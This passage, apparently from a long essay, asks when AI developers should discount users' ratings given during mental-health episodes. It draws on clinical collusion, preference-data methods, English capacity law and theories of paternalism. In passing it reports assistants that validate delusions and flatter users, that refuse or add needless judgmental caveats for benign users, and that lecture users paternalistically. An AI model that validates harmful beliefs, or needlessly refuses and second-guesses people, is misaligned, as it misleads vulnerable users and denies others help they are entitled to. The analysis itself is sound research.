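A wrong flag does more harm when it changes the answer a person receives. A woman with a real stalker asks how to check her car for a tracker, and the assistant asks whether she has been sleeping. She needed practical help, and she can tell from the question that the assistant doesn't believe her. Fifteen people are wrongly flagged for each person rightly flagged. Changing the answer therefore does more good than harm only if the average benefit to someone in an episode is more than 15 times the average harm to someone wrongly flagged.

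A small change, such as a gentle question added to an otherwise full answer, might meet that condition. A refusal would be less likely to meet it, as would a switch to another model mid-conversation, which ChatGPT users objected to in 2025. The trade-off is more favorable for suicidal planning, where a correct flag might save a life. With 1,500 people affected per million, a detector of the same accuracy would raise seven wrong flags for each correct one.

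Overriding users' ratings starts as a decision about training data, but it later changes the answers given to everyone whose conversation resembles the flagged ones. A company that does this should therefore consider the harm to people like the woman with the stalker, even though it never flagged her during the conversation.

OpenAI has begun to measure part of this downside, and found GPT-6 Astra less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add needlessly judgmental caveats. It also tested Astra with a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. This might help distinguish the novelist from the man who believes his flat is bugged, since the novelist's other chats would probably be about chapters and literary agents.

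### Collusion

Psychiatrists use the term "collusion" for accepting an unreliable account without checking it. The psychiatrist Hina Tahseen applies the idea to AI training in *When AI Colludes* (*JMIR Mental Health*, May 2026). In the clinic, collusion is an error whether or not the patient is being honest. A patient who fears detention may play down psychotic symptoms, while one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate distress. A good clinician compares the account with what they observe, what relatives report and how the illness usually develops. Tahseen describes this as testing the account rather than disbelieving it.

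Tahseen argues that an AI system can fall into something like collusion when nobody has assessed how reliable a person's input is, optimization rewards agreement with that input, and nothing checks it against anything else. She thinks conversations with users and training on preferences routinely meet these conditions. The analogy is weaker for the first stage of training, on large collections of text, because that stage doesn't reward the model for agreeing with a particular person.

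OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o mostly fits her description, except for the third condition. OpenAI had expert testers as a check but overruled them. A company can therefore have a check on ratings and still collude if that check can't change the outcome.

Tahseen identifies limits to the comparison with a clinic. An AI system has no intentions and no emotional reaction to a patient. Millions of unidentified users take the patient's place, and the clinician's role is shared by data curators and raters, who have no professional duty to a particular person. Equally important, a psychiatrist who doubts a patient's story can ask another question, call a relative or see the patient again, but a company usually has only the transcript and the user's rating.

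Tahseen's main practical proposal is a clinical standard for preference data. Clinicians would write rules for when raters should prefer an answer that challenges a distorted account over one that affirms it, with particular attention to psychosis, mania and crises. Developers would publish the rules, report how consistently raters applied them and compare the model's behavior before and after training on the resulting data. She also wants international guidelines for trustworthy AI in health care to require developers to check whether their data depend on unreliable self-reports.

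Tahseen somewhat overstates the novelty of her proposal when she writes that this expertise is "currently absent" from the design of preference data. OpenAI's clinicians had been writing and rating answers months earlier, and OpenAI had reported how much they agreed and how its models compared. But OpenAI did not include the guides in its October post, so outsiders can't check what graders are supposed to do when a user sounds persecuted. The clinicians also judged answers, whereas Tahseen is mainly concerned with whether to believe the user's own account or rating.

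Tahseen presents the article as a conceptual contribution and has not tested the proposal. She leaves open whether involving clinicians makes models safer. She wants to keep the clinicians accountable through people with experience of mental illness, transparent criteria and outside audits.

### A definition of welfare that would miss the problem

Clinicians' time is scarce, so a company also has to decide whose preferences to spend it on. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes welfare-aware preference acquisition, a method for allocating a limited number of human ratings. A language model predicts which of two answers each person would prefer. The company then asks people about a small share of the comparisons and trains on the model's predictions for the rest.

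For each person, Ding and colleagues define a score, U:

U = 1 − the average of (predicted probability − actual choice)²

The actual choice is 1 if the person prefers the first answer and 0 if they prefer the second. Once the company has asked about a comparison, its error is zero. Overall welfare is a weighted combination of everyone's scores, and the value of asking one more question is roughly:

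value ≈ expected error removed × the person's weight × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

A developer can give more weight to a chosen group. The last factor gives more weight to people whose preferences the data capture poorly, and lowering ρ increases that extra weight. At ρ = −5, for example, a question to someone with a score of 0.77 counts about 58% more than the same question to someone with a score of 0.87.

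Ding and colleagues tested the method by training models on four collections of invented people whose preferences a language model had labeled. Asking about only 20% of the comparisons produced 75 to 86% of the average improvement from using the correct label for every comparison. The next best method produced 50 to 59%. They also tested the selection of questions, but not the training, on survey answers from 3,130 real people in the United States.

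When ρ was 1, giving double weight to a random tenth of the invented people raised their scores in the training data by 9 to 10 percentage points. But it used more than a third of the questions and lowered the average for everyone. After training, the choice of priorities made little difference. In the two collections where the team varied the priorities, each measure of how well the model predicted preferences changed by at most 0.13 points.

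This method would not detect a rating that goes against the rater's own interests, because its "welfare" score measures how accurately the training data record people's stated preferences. If the man who believes his flat is bugged prefers the validating answer, recording that preference correctly raises his score, even if the answer harms him.

The method might even look for such ratings. Suppose the predictive model gives him a 70% chance of preferring the grounding answer, as it would for most people. Ding and colleagues use a group of other models to estimate where the first one is wrong, and suppose these recognize his episode and put the chance at only 10%. The expected error is then:

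0.1 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.9 × 0.7² = 0.45

For an ordinary user, for whom the other models also predict 70%, the expected error is 0.21. Asking the man is worth more than twice as much, so he would be among the first people the company asked. If the company gave vulnerable users extra weight out of concern for them, it would ask him even sooner.

The same method could be useful if a clinician, or the man himself after recovery, chose the better answer. It would direct their limited time to the conversations where a model's predictions were likely to be most wrong. Ding and colleagues did not test this, and someone would still have to decide whose choice counts as correct.

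### Clinicians who disagree or share a mistake

Clinicians' judgment is imperfect too. Experts in OpenAI's program agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that the company needed to do much more work with experts to understand "what is the ideal path forward".

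Clinicians' judgments can still be useful despite this much disagreement. If each clinician independently picked the better answer 85% of the time, two of them would agree 74% of the time, near the middle of OpenAI's range. A majority of three would be right about 94% of the time, and a majority of five about 97%. The average can hide hard cases, though. Clinicians may agree almost perfectly about obvious delusions and split evenly over whether to mention a hotline. An even split gives both answers the same reward, which is reasonable when the experts don't know which is better.

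Adding more clinicians won't correct a mistake that most of them share, just as adding more ratings from people in an episode doesn't correct theirs. Clinicians may prefer cautious answers because their profession blames them more for a missed suicide risk than for an unnecessary referral. They mostly see people who became ill enough to need care, which may make a strange belief look more dangerous than it usually is. They also don't learn what the person did after the transcript ends, so they can agree with one another and still be wrong about what helps.

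Culture can also affect clinicians' judgments. A widow who says her late husband speaks to her at night may be describing an ordinary part of mourning in her community, but a clinician from elsewhere may take it for a symptom. OpenAI's network covers 60 countries, which should help, but the company reported only one range for agreement, with no breakdown by country or profession, so readers can't tell whether the clinicians disagreed at random or along cultural lines.

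Even the answers OpenAI published as examples are open to criticism. In one, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and ChatGPT replies that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." Therapists usually avoid contradicting a delusion so directly, though the rest of the answer is kind and practical. In another, a user says they like talking to AI more than to people. ChatGPT encourages human company, then asks what makes talking to it feel better. Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer article, doubted that asking someone what they liked about him would discourage dependence.

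These objections are a reason to check clinicians' judgments, not to go back to relying on thumbs-up ratings from people in a crisis. Clinicians don't share the delusion, so they are better able to decide whether an answer should question it, though they have less of an advantage in judging how the questioning will sound to someone who believes it.

### Asking people who have recovered

People who have recovered from an episode could help with that second judgment. They can now see the belief as false, and they may remember which remarks made them suspicious or ashamed and which ones they took seriously. Allan Brooks, for example, could compare ChatGPT's validation with the answer from Gemini that helped him out of his delusion. OpenAI doesn't mention former patients in its description of its raters. Tahseen asks for people with lived experience to help govern such programs, though she doesn't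 specifically propose them as raters.

Ratings from people who have recovered would have their own errors. The panel would leave out people who died, remain ill or want nothing more to do with chatbots. Those who took part might favor whatever had helped them, even if it would have frightened somebody else. They might also misremember. For example, a man who has spent a year wishing someone had challenged him may overestimate how well he would have taken it at the time.

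Tahseen gives the example of patients who, after years in institutions, have absorbed a view of their own needs that is very different from a standard assessment. Recovered raters who had learned to describe their illness in their doctors' terms might similarly repeat the clinicians' view instead of checking it. Rereading conversations about a past crisis could also distress these raters, so a company would need to get their informed consent and give them an easy way to stop.

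A company could start by showing the same pairs of answers to clinicians and recovered patients, without telling either group how the other had voted. It wouldn't need millions of ratings. If 28 of 40 recovered patients preferred one answer, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to show a majority but not to settle a close question. Some pairs should differ only in wording, such as a flat denial of the microphones and a gentler expression of the same doubt. The company would have good reason to listen to the patients on these pairs. If the groups disagreed about whether to question the belief at all, the company would need to find out how users had fared after each kind of answer.

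## How mental capacity law decides when a choice can be set aside

A psychiatrist may be sure that a patient is choosing badly and still have no right to overrule him. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs when someone may make a decision for a person aged 16 or over. Others must first establish that the person is unable to make the decision himself, and only then consider what would be good for him.

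The Mental Capacity Act covers most choices, from surgery to where to live. The one large exception is the Mental Health Act 1983, which allows doctors to detain people and treat their mental disorder on the basis of illness and risk, even if they have the capacity to refuse.

### Four abilities

Section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that everyone has capacity. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable help has failed, and an unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity. Courts settle disputes on the balance of probabilities, so if the evidence is evenly split, the person keeps the right to decide.

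Section 3 lists four things a person must be able to do:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain it, if only for a short time
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision
- communicate the decision by any means

Someone who can't do one of these can't make the decision. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of each choice and of not choosing.

Under section 2, the inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which can be temporary. A judge should consider whether the person can make the decision before considering the impairment. ICLR (2025), a publisher of law reports, summarized a case in which a man won an appeal after a judge had started from his impairments and reasoned that they left him unable to decide. An assessor who starts with the diagnosis can easily mistake odd remarks for symptoms.

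The test can give one person different results for different decisions. Suppose the man who believes that his flat is bugged wants to spend his savings on a search for microphones. He may be able to repeat the explanation that there is probably nothing to find, but if his delusion prevents him from giving it any weight, he fails the third part of the test. He may still be able to decide whether to have a hernia operation.

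The law presumes that people have capacity, but this does not remove the need to check. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026) describes a case in which a London council assessed a man's care needs without assessing his capacity. The first judge thought the presumption allowed this. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that whenever there is reason to doubt a person's capacity, a qualified professional must assess it before the council completes its needs assessment.

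### Re C

The test grew partly out of a case the High Court decided in October 1993, usually cited as Re C (1994). C was 68, had chronic paranoid schizophrenia and had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. According to *Capacity* (Wheeler, 2023), he had delusions of an international medical career in which he had never lost a patient.

That September, C developed gangrene in his foot. A surgeon estimated that he had at most a 15% chance of surviving without amputation below the knee. C replied that he would "rather die with two feet than live with one." The surgeon would not amputate without C's consent. C agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, which averted the immediate danger. When the hospital refused to promise that it would never amputate against his will, C went to court.

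*The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, gives the fullest account of the evidence. C's own psychiatrist was firmly convinced that he could not make the decision. The judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, gave her view less weight, partly because nobody had told her that the danger had receded. He thought her belief that C was about to die had influenced her assessment of his capacity. The rule on unwise decisions is meant to prevent this mistake, since the more alarming a choice looks, the more tempting it is to conclude that the person can't be capable of making it.

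An outside psychiatrist thought that schizophrenia had reduced C's capacity without removing it. C had persecutory delusions, but there was no evidence that he blamed the staff for the condition of his foot. The surgeon said that many of his other patients had refused amputations and that the operation carried a 15% risk of death.

Thorpe divided the decision into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. Belief was the difficult stage, because even the psychiatrist who supported C said that C did not really believe he might soon die. The psychiatrist could not tell whether this was because of illness or ordinary conviction. Thorpe found that C believed the information "in his own way" and had made a clear choice. He barred the hospital from amputating, then or later, without C's written consent.

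That finding was generous to C, but others had to prove that he lacked capacity, and they had not done so. Wheeler reports that C probably lived for at least ten more years and died of heart disease. Capacity depends on how a person makes a decision, not on how the decision turns out, so neither his survival nor an early death would show whether the ruling was right.

The 2005 Act kept most of Thorpe's test but replaced the requirement to believe the information with a requirement to be able to use it. A delusion about the decision itself can still mean that a person lacks capacity. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Unwanted amputation and its likely aftermath* (2020) describes a man, "Mr Smith", who also had paranoid schizophrenia and a blackened foot. He believed that a former neighbor was causing the pain with a gadget, so he could not understand what was wrong with his foot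 or what the treatment was for. C and Mr Smith had the same diagnosis and faced much the same operation, but they differed in what their delusions were about.

### After a finding of incapacity

When someone lacks capacity, whoever decides for them must act in their best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well. Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires the decision-maker to consider more than medical opinion. They must consider whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity, which may be a reason to wait. They must also consider the person's past and present wishes, especially anything written while the person had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced the choice. Where practicable, they must consult carers and anyone the person has named.

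A person's present wishes count even if illness has shaped them. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*, a 2015 amputation case, the judge found that an elderly man lacked capacity but refused to authorize the operation. Catholic Medical Quarterly (2016) quotes the judge's reason: "There is a difference between fighting on someone's behalf and fighting them." Mr B's refusal was not legally binding, but forcing surgery on a man so strongly opposed to it would still have harmed him.

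### Instructions for a future episode

People whose mental illness comes and goes can make a psychiatric advance directive while they are well, saying how they want to be treated when they are ill. English law allows adults to refuse particular treatments in advance. A valid refusal generally binds doctors, but detention under the Mental Health Act can override it for psychiatric treatment.

In a self-binding directive, a person consents in advance to admission or treatment that they expect to refuse, and can't revoke this consent during the kind of crisis it was written for. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens safely. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* notes that the Netherlands has explicit legislation on them. Germany does not, although it makes ordinary advance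 directives binding in mental health care.

These directives matter most at the start of an episode, when a person is sleeping three hours a night and talking fast but might still pass the capacity test. This is also when overruling the person is hardest to justify, because the usual rule is that a present refusal counts while someone has capacity. Once they have lost it, others can decide for them, guided by what they wrote.

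### What people with bipolar disorder think

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analyzed a survey by the charity Bipolar UK's mailing list. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13% were unsure and 10% were against. The researchers then studied the written reasons of 565 of them:

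| Reason or concern | In favor (463 people) | Unsure (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking when ill can be valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as getting treatment or reducing risk | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm to rights, autonomy or self-respect | Under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Problems with writing or applying the statement | 14% | 97% | 51% |

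Supporters mostly described a definite change in their thinking, and fewer mentioned avoiding particular dangers. One wrote that in a depressive state "I want to die, when I'm not I don't." Another, who had given staff permission to detain them if necessary, said, "It gives back the power to me."

Opponents of these statements had reasons beyond denying that they became ill. One person enjoyed being manic, was productive and made important life changes while manic, and expected psychiatrists to insist on treating the mania anyway. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Many worried that a statement would go out of date and could bind someone who had changed their mind while well but had not updated the document.

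The 77% probably overstates support among people with bipolar disorder generally. Only 5.6% of the mailing list completed the survey, and people interested in planning ahead were more likely to respond. The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea" and asked about respecting an advance care plan, without mentioning forced treatment. But many respondents knew what forced treatment could involve. Of the supporters who gave reasons, 36% had been detained at least once, compared with 25% of the opponents.

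If most respondents were well when they answered, the survey mainly shows that people who are well want their judgment when well to override their judgment when ill, and a larger sample would not remove this circularity. The opponent who valued mania rejected that ranking. The survey gives good grounds for offering these directives to people who want them, but not for assuming that everyone with the diagnosis would agree to one. Most respondents also seemed to assume that a directive would apply only after they had lost capacity, so their answers are weak support for binding someone who still has it.

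### Advance choice documents in England and Wales

Parliament has since created a weaker tool, the advance choice document. Section 44 of the Mental Health Act 2025 defines it as a written statement that a person makes while they have capacity, setting out their decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission, detention or inpatient treatment in case they later lack capacity. Health bodies must arrange for people to get information about these documents and help writing them. When doing this, they must consider the particular value of making one within a year of leaving hospital, while the person's memory of the last episode is fresh.

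Clinicians will have to consider the document but won't have to follow it. NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, says they will need to give a reason for departing from it. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) notes that the Act does not create the statutory right to such a document that a parliamentary committee had recommended.

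These provisions are not yet in force. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists a few sections that took effect on February 18, 2026, but section 44 is not among them, and the remaining sections have no timetable. People can already write down their wishes, and the 2005 Act requires anyone judging their best interests to consider those wishes.

### The objection from disability rights

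Some critics reject the whole approach. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to recognize that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life." *Supported Decision-Making and Paradigm Shifts* explains the difference between mental and legal capacity, on which the dispute depends. Mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions, which varies. Legal capacity is the standing to have rights and exercise them, for example by signing a contract or refusing an operation.

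The 2005 Act makes a person's legal capacity for a decision depend on their mental capacity to make it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects that connection in *General comment No. 1* (2014), holding that "perceived or actual deficits in mental capacity" must not justify denying legal capacity (quoted in *Best interests, benefit, will and preference*). The Committee wants states to abolish substituted decision-making, in which one person decides for another, and replace it with support that respects the person's will and preferences. If nobody can tell what these are, others should act on their best interpretation of them rather than on the person's best interests.

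The Committee has a strong point about equality. Someone who fails to weigh information because he is stubborn, in love or badly advised usually keeps the right to decide, but someone who fails because of schizophrenia can lose it. If the law dropped its reference to impairment, it would treat them alike, but courts could then overrule many more people.

Critics reply that the Committee's alternative is unclear on the points that matter. *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* argues that the Committee's comment never precisely defines "will and preferences" or the "best interests" approach the Committee wants to replace. Suppose a woman writes when well that she wants treatment for mania, then refuses it while manic. Both wishes are clear without interpretation, and supporters who follow one overrule the other.

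Gergel and colleagues say that many people with bipolar disorder want others to overrule them during an episode and see this as an exercise of autonomy. The Committee itself supports advance planning, but without some test of capacity, it is hard to say when a plan should take effect. Canada avoided part of the conflict by entering a reservation to Article 12, mainly to protect its laws on substituted decision-making, according to *Is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Impacting Mental Health Laws and Policies in High-Income Countries?* The Committee's comments are authoritative but don't bind English courts, which continue to apply the 2005 Act.

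### What a reader of chat logs lacks

The legal test depends on an interview. To find out whether a person can't weigh the information or just hasn't heard it properly, an assessor can explain a risk in simpler words, ask him to repeat it back, and return the next morning if he was tired or frightened. Someone reading a transcript for a company has only what the user chose to type. The man who says his flat is bugged may never have mentioned the other explanations he considered. An assistant could ask him about them during the conversation, but he might give whatever answer got him the help he wanted.

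An assessor also needs a specific decision to assess, and how she describes it can change the result. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the Supreme Court considered whether a man had capacity to decide about sexual relations, and held that he needed to understand that the other person must consent too. If a thumbs-up is a decision to tell the company that an answer was welcome, almost everyone who gives one has the capacity to do so, including people with severe delusions. If it is a decision about how a future model should treat other people, the relevant information includes how ratings affect training, which no one has explained to most healthy users. Under either description, the capacity test is not a good way to separate reliable ratings from misleading ones.

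Relatives, doctors and old records can help an assessor check a person's account. A husband might know that his wife always gives away money at the start of a manic episode, or that she has been generous all her life. A chat log may include neither fact. The detector in the earlier example would be a poor substitute for this evidence. Only about 6% of the people it flagged showed signs of psychosis or mania, and some of those would still have capacity, so a flag alone would fall far short of showing incapacity on the balance of probabilities.

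Finally, people can challenge a finding that they lack capacity. East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* describes informal meetings, complaints procedures, and independent advocates for people who face serious medical treatment without family or friends to help them. C could go to court because he knew what the hospital wanted to do to him, but a user can't challenge a company's decision to drop their ratings if the company doesn't tell them about it.

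## When to discount a rating, and how that differs from paternalism

A company deciding how to use a thumbs-up has to judge how well the rating indicates whether the answer was good for the user. It can do this without deciding whether the user is able to run their own life. The reasons for doubting a rating, and the remedies, differ from case to case.

### Missing facts, disowned wishes and passing states

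The man who believes his flat is bugged is missing a fact. A company has to get that fact from someone else, because he would probably give the same rating if asked again tomorrow.

The driver who asks twelve times about the cyclist has the facts but may not want to keep asking, and only she can say whether she does. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes a similar gap in social media feeds. He quotes a simplified formula for ranking posts in which a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like, and a comment three times as much. The formula has no term for whether people wish they scrolled less. Brown argues that such signals frustrate people's second-order desires and that users should have more control over what the system recommends. For the driver, that control could be a setting she chooses on a calm day that tells the assistant to stop reassuring her after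 the second question.

A man who asks for help with a plan to end his life may understand the facts and, for the moment, mean what he says. But his wish may not last, so the right response is to keep him safe and ask him later what he wants.

In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes judgments that are mistaken by the person's own standards, including those of her "true" or "ideal" self, from judgments that are mistaken only by someone else's. If the driver wants to stop asking, her ratings are mistaken by her own standards. The man who believes his flat is bugged cares whether the microphones exist, so his ratings are also mistaken by his own standards. The suicidal man is a harder case. His own standards count against his rating if he has wanted to live for most of his life. But if he has wanted to die for years, a company that sets his rating aside is applying its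 own standards and should admit that.

### What makes an act paternalistic

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions. One person treats another paternalistically by doing something that:

- interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy
- goes ahead without their consent
- has no motive except the belief that it will do them good

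Dworkin finds interference the hardest condition to apply. He imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so Dworkin sees no interference with the child's liberty. He leaves open the case of a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal.

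Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the standard example of justified interference. Someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks anyone may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, others may warn him but must let him decide. Mill makes an exception for children and anyone who is delirious or too excited or absorbed to think clearly.

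In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg developed that exception into a general standard. On his account, a choice becomes less voluntary the more compulsion, misinformation, excitement or clouded judgment affects it, so the standard can cover the driver, the man with the bugged flat and the man in a suicidal crisis. Soft paternalism permits interference when a choice is not voluntary enough, or just long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also permits interference with informed and voluntary choices.

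Feinberg tests the standard on a patient, Mr. Roe, who asks Dr. Doe for a drug that will injure him. If Roe insists the drug is harmless, he is wrong about a medical fact, and stopping him protects him from his own ignorance. If he says he wants to be injured, the wish is so odd that others may presume something has impaired his judgment, though he must have a chance to prove otherwise. If he says the pleasure is worth the risk, the answer depends on the drug. Feinberg would not ban one with risks like those of tobacco, but if the drug gave an hour of mild euphoria and then a painful death, others could again presume that Roe's judgment was impaired.

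In his later work Feinberg required a choice to be "voluntary enough", with a higher threshold for graver and less reversible harms. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, accepts much of this account but rejects Feinberg's absolute ban on hard paternalism. He points out that the same right can be breached slightly or severely. Stealing someone's spare shirt button violates their property rights but barely harms them, and a seat-belt law restricts people far less than a theocracy that dictates how they live. Arneson would allow hard paternalism where the interference is slight and the person has a great deal to lose. By that reasoning, a company could often justify ignoring a thumbs-up even if doing so were hard paternalism.

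### Evidence or a vote

The usual argument that discounting a rating is not paternalism is that a thumbs-up is evidence about an answer, and a company that gives the evidence little weight blocks no choice. The user has already received the answer and keeps it. Like the child in Dworkin's example, the user has lost nothing they had a claim to. Mill writes that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that the thing chosen is "desirable, or at the least endurable" to them. If so, a less voluntary choice is weaker evidence.

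The argument fails if a rating is more like a vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for paid annotators, which also apply to users. Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' own judgment to new cases, so the designers can overrule them freely. Under the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't, and the designers may leave out people who lack the relevant knowledge. Under the authority model, raters are a kind of "mini-legislature", and the designers have a reason to follow their decision even if they disagree with it.

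An ordinary thumbs-up is evidence rather than a vote, so dropping psychiatric patients' ratings isn't like taking away their right to vote. Coyne thinks that annotators gain the authority of voters only if they are a random or representative sample and the company agrees to give it to them. People who click a thumbs button have selected themselves, and companies don't normally promise to follow the result.

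A rating is better evidence on some questions than on others. The man's beliefs are poor evidence of whether his flat is bugged, but he knows best whether a reply felt cold to him. Coyne recommends treating feedback as authoritative on political controversies, where reasonable people disagree and a company has no special standing to decide. How frankly an assistant should discuss assisted dying may be such a question. If so, a company should let a representative group decide, rather than its own staff or the users who click most often.

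### Strangers, and the same user later

Ratings also affect other people. Mill's principle protects choices that concern only the person making them, but a thumbs-up helps determine what an assistant tells strangers. A company that discounts a rating to protect those strangers isn't acting only for the rater's good, so it doesn't meet Dworkin's motive condition for paternalism.

A company that drops one man's ratings may still be acting paternalistically toward other users if it does so to keep a validating answer from people who would have wanted it. Dworkin uses the term "impure paternalism" for cases like a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers who would have accepted the risk. Whether the company's paternalism is soft or hard depends on the other users' state of mind, not the man's.

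The man may also be one of the people affected. After the company retrains its model, he comes back for more help finding the microphones, and the assistant asks how he has been sleeping. On this view, the company has only postponed the interference and made it harder for him to see who decided on it.

This objection holds for the policy of dropping such ratings, but not for dropping a single one. Suppose 10,000 users in an episode each compare a grounding answer with a validating one, and 90% prefer the validating answer. Dropping one man's rating changes that percentage by about a thousandth of a point, too little to affect what he is told later. Dropping all 10,000 removes a reward gap of 2.20 in favor of validation and could change the answer completely. A company therefore has to justify the policy by the answers it leads to.

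Some of those answers would interfere with the man more than others. For Dworkin, withholding information that a person has a right to is a clear case of interference. The company would therefore be close to paternalism if the new model hid basic facts about listening devices. But if the model shared those facts and no longer agreed that the neighbors were listening, he would lose only its agreement, which nobody has a right to.

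These arguments give most support to discounting, because strangers may benefit and the company only stops pushing the model toward one answer.

Overriding a rating is harder to defend than discounting it, because it also requires evidence that the answer the user disliked is better. It also interferes more with the user later, since the company deliberately trains the assistant to give him what he disliked. A company that overrode every rating that favored validation could end up training an assistant like the one in conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe. It told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating, careers and drugs, while the users kept asking for its permission, in some cases over 200 exchanges or more.

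Of the three, refusing a request is the closest to paternalism. A request is a choice about what to do now, so the argument that ratings are only evidence doesn't apply, and the argument about harm to strangers applies only if the request endangers them. But the user can at least see a refusal, and a company may have a motive other than the user's good, such as not wanting to take part in a death.

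*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) describes the dilemma as it arises within a conversation. Overriding a request undermines the user's autonomy and trust, and heavy restrictions lead people to leave or find a way around them, but uncritical compliance neglects a duty of care. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a training principle against paternalism: the model should make risks clear and then respect the person's choice on matters "legitimately theirs to decide". Mill would likewise let someone cross the bridge if they knew it might collapse. But it is hard to tell whether a person in a manic episode understands the risk in the same way.

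### Five tests on three raters

Suppose three people each give a thumbs-up to an answer about something drastic.

- A woman in a manic episode has slept three hours a night for a week. She wants to spend all her savings on a mission to end war, and the assistant has praised the plan and drawn up a budget.
- A man has recently converted to a strict religious faith. He believes that God has called him to give away most of what he owns, and the assistant has helped him choose charities and prepare to tell his family.
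- A woman dying of cancer has asked what assisted dying involves and whether it is legal where she lives. The assistant has answered frankly, after an earlier reply that gave only a crisis number.

Most people would probably discount the first woman's rating and count the other two, so a good test should do the same. None of the five tests below manages this reliably:

| Discount the rating if... | Manic woman | Convert | Dying woman |
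|---|---|---|---|
| The answer contains something harmful | May wrongly count it | May wrongly discount it | May wrongly discount it |
| The rater lacks relevant facts | Discounts it only if her plan rests on a factual mistake | Can't decide | Usually counts it |
| The rater later regrets the choice | Discounts it only if she comes to regret it | Wrongly discounts it if he loses his faith | May never get a result |
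| Illness impairs the rater's capacity for this judgment | Discounts it if someone can detect the impairment | Counts it | Counts it, unless the company presumes that she is ill |
| Counting the rating would harm others | Discounts it | Depends on who else asks | May wrongly discount it |

Checking for harmful content works for an answer that helps a suicidal person with a plan. It works less well for the budget, which could be useful to a charity founder with money to spare. A filter that reacts to any discussion of ending one's life would also catch the dying woman's answer, because it dealt with her question. Feinberg suggests judging a risk by the probability and severity of the harm, the chance of success, the value of the goal to the person, and whether a safer route exists. Outsiders can estimate most of these, but not how much the person values the goal. The convert, for example,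 may value obeying God more than everything he owns.

If the manic woman believes that a government will refund her, she is missing facts, which is a good reason to discount her rating. If she says that peace is worth her savings, she is more like the Mr. Roe who accepts the risk for the pleasure, and there may be no fact to correct. A company can't check the convert's belief that God called him. It would be judging his religion if it treated the belief as false, but it could miss a grandiose delusion expressed in religious terms if it ignored all religious claims. The dying woman might be mistaken about how well doctors could control her pain, but she would find that out through a frank conversation.

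Regret often comes too late or not at all. Many Claude users who acted on false beliefs expressed no regret, and the manic woman may recover and still value the mission. The convert might leave his faith in ten years and wish he had kept his money, but that wouldn't show he had judged badly at the time. Arneson illustrates this part of Feinberg's view with the example of young people who start smoking even though they know older smokers tend to regret it. Their later regret doesn't make the choice less voluntary. Regret is better evidence against a rating when the person has recovered an ability or learned a fact than when their values have changed.

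Testing for impaired capacity comes closest to the right results, but a company can rarely establish impairment from a transcript, and a person in early mania might pass a full assessment. The test would also miss the driver, who has capacity all day. Feinberg allows us to infer impairment from the choice itself when hardly anyone would make that choice in a calm state, and he would always presume a wish for suicide to be nonvoluntary until someone shows otherwise. But he combines the presumption with a hearing on whether the choice is the person's own, not on whether it is wise. The dying woman might well satisfy such a hearing, but a company collecting thumbs ratings doesn't hold one. If it adopted only the presumption, it would never count her rating.

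There is good reason to discount the manic woman's rating, because praise for missions could harm other people in mania. But someone in a suicidal crisis might ask the same question as the dying woman. Suppose 1,000 people ask it, of whom 900 are dying and 100 are in a crisis. A frank answer does each dying person one unit of good and each person in a crisis ten units of harm, so giving it to everyone does 900 units of good and 1,000 of harm. If the assistant can recognize 80 of the 100 people in a crisis and respond to them differently, without misidentifying any of the dying, the harm falls to 200 while the good stays at 900. The company then has good reason to count the dying woman's rating, but only for conversations like hers.

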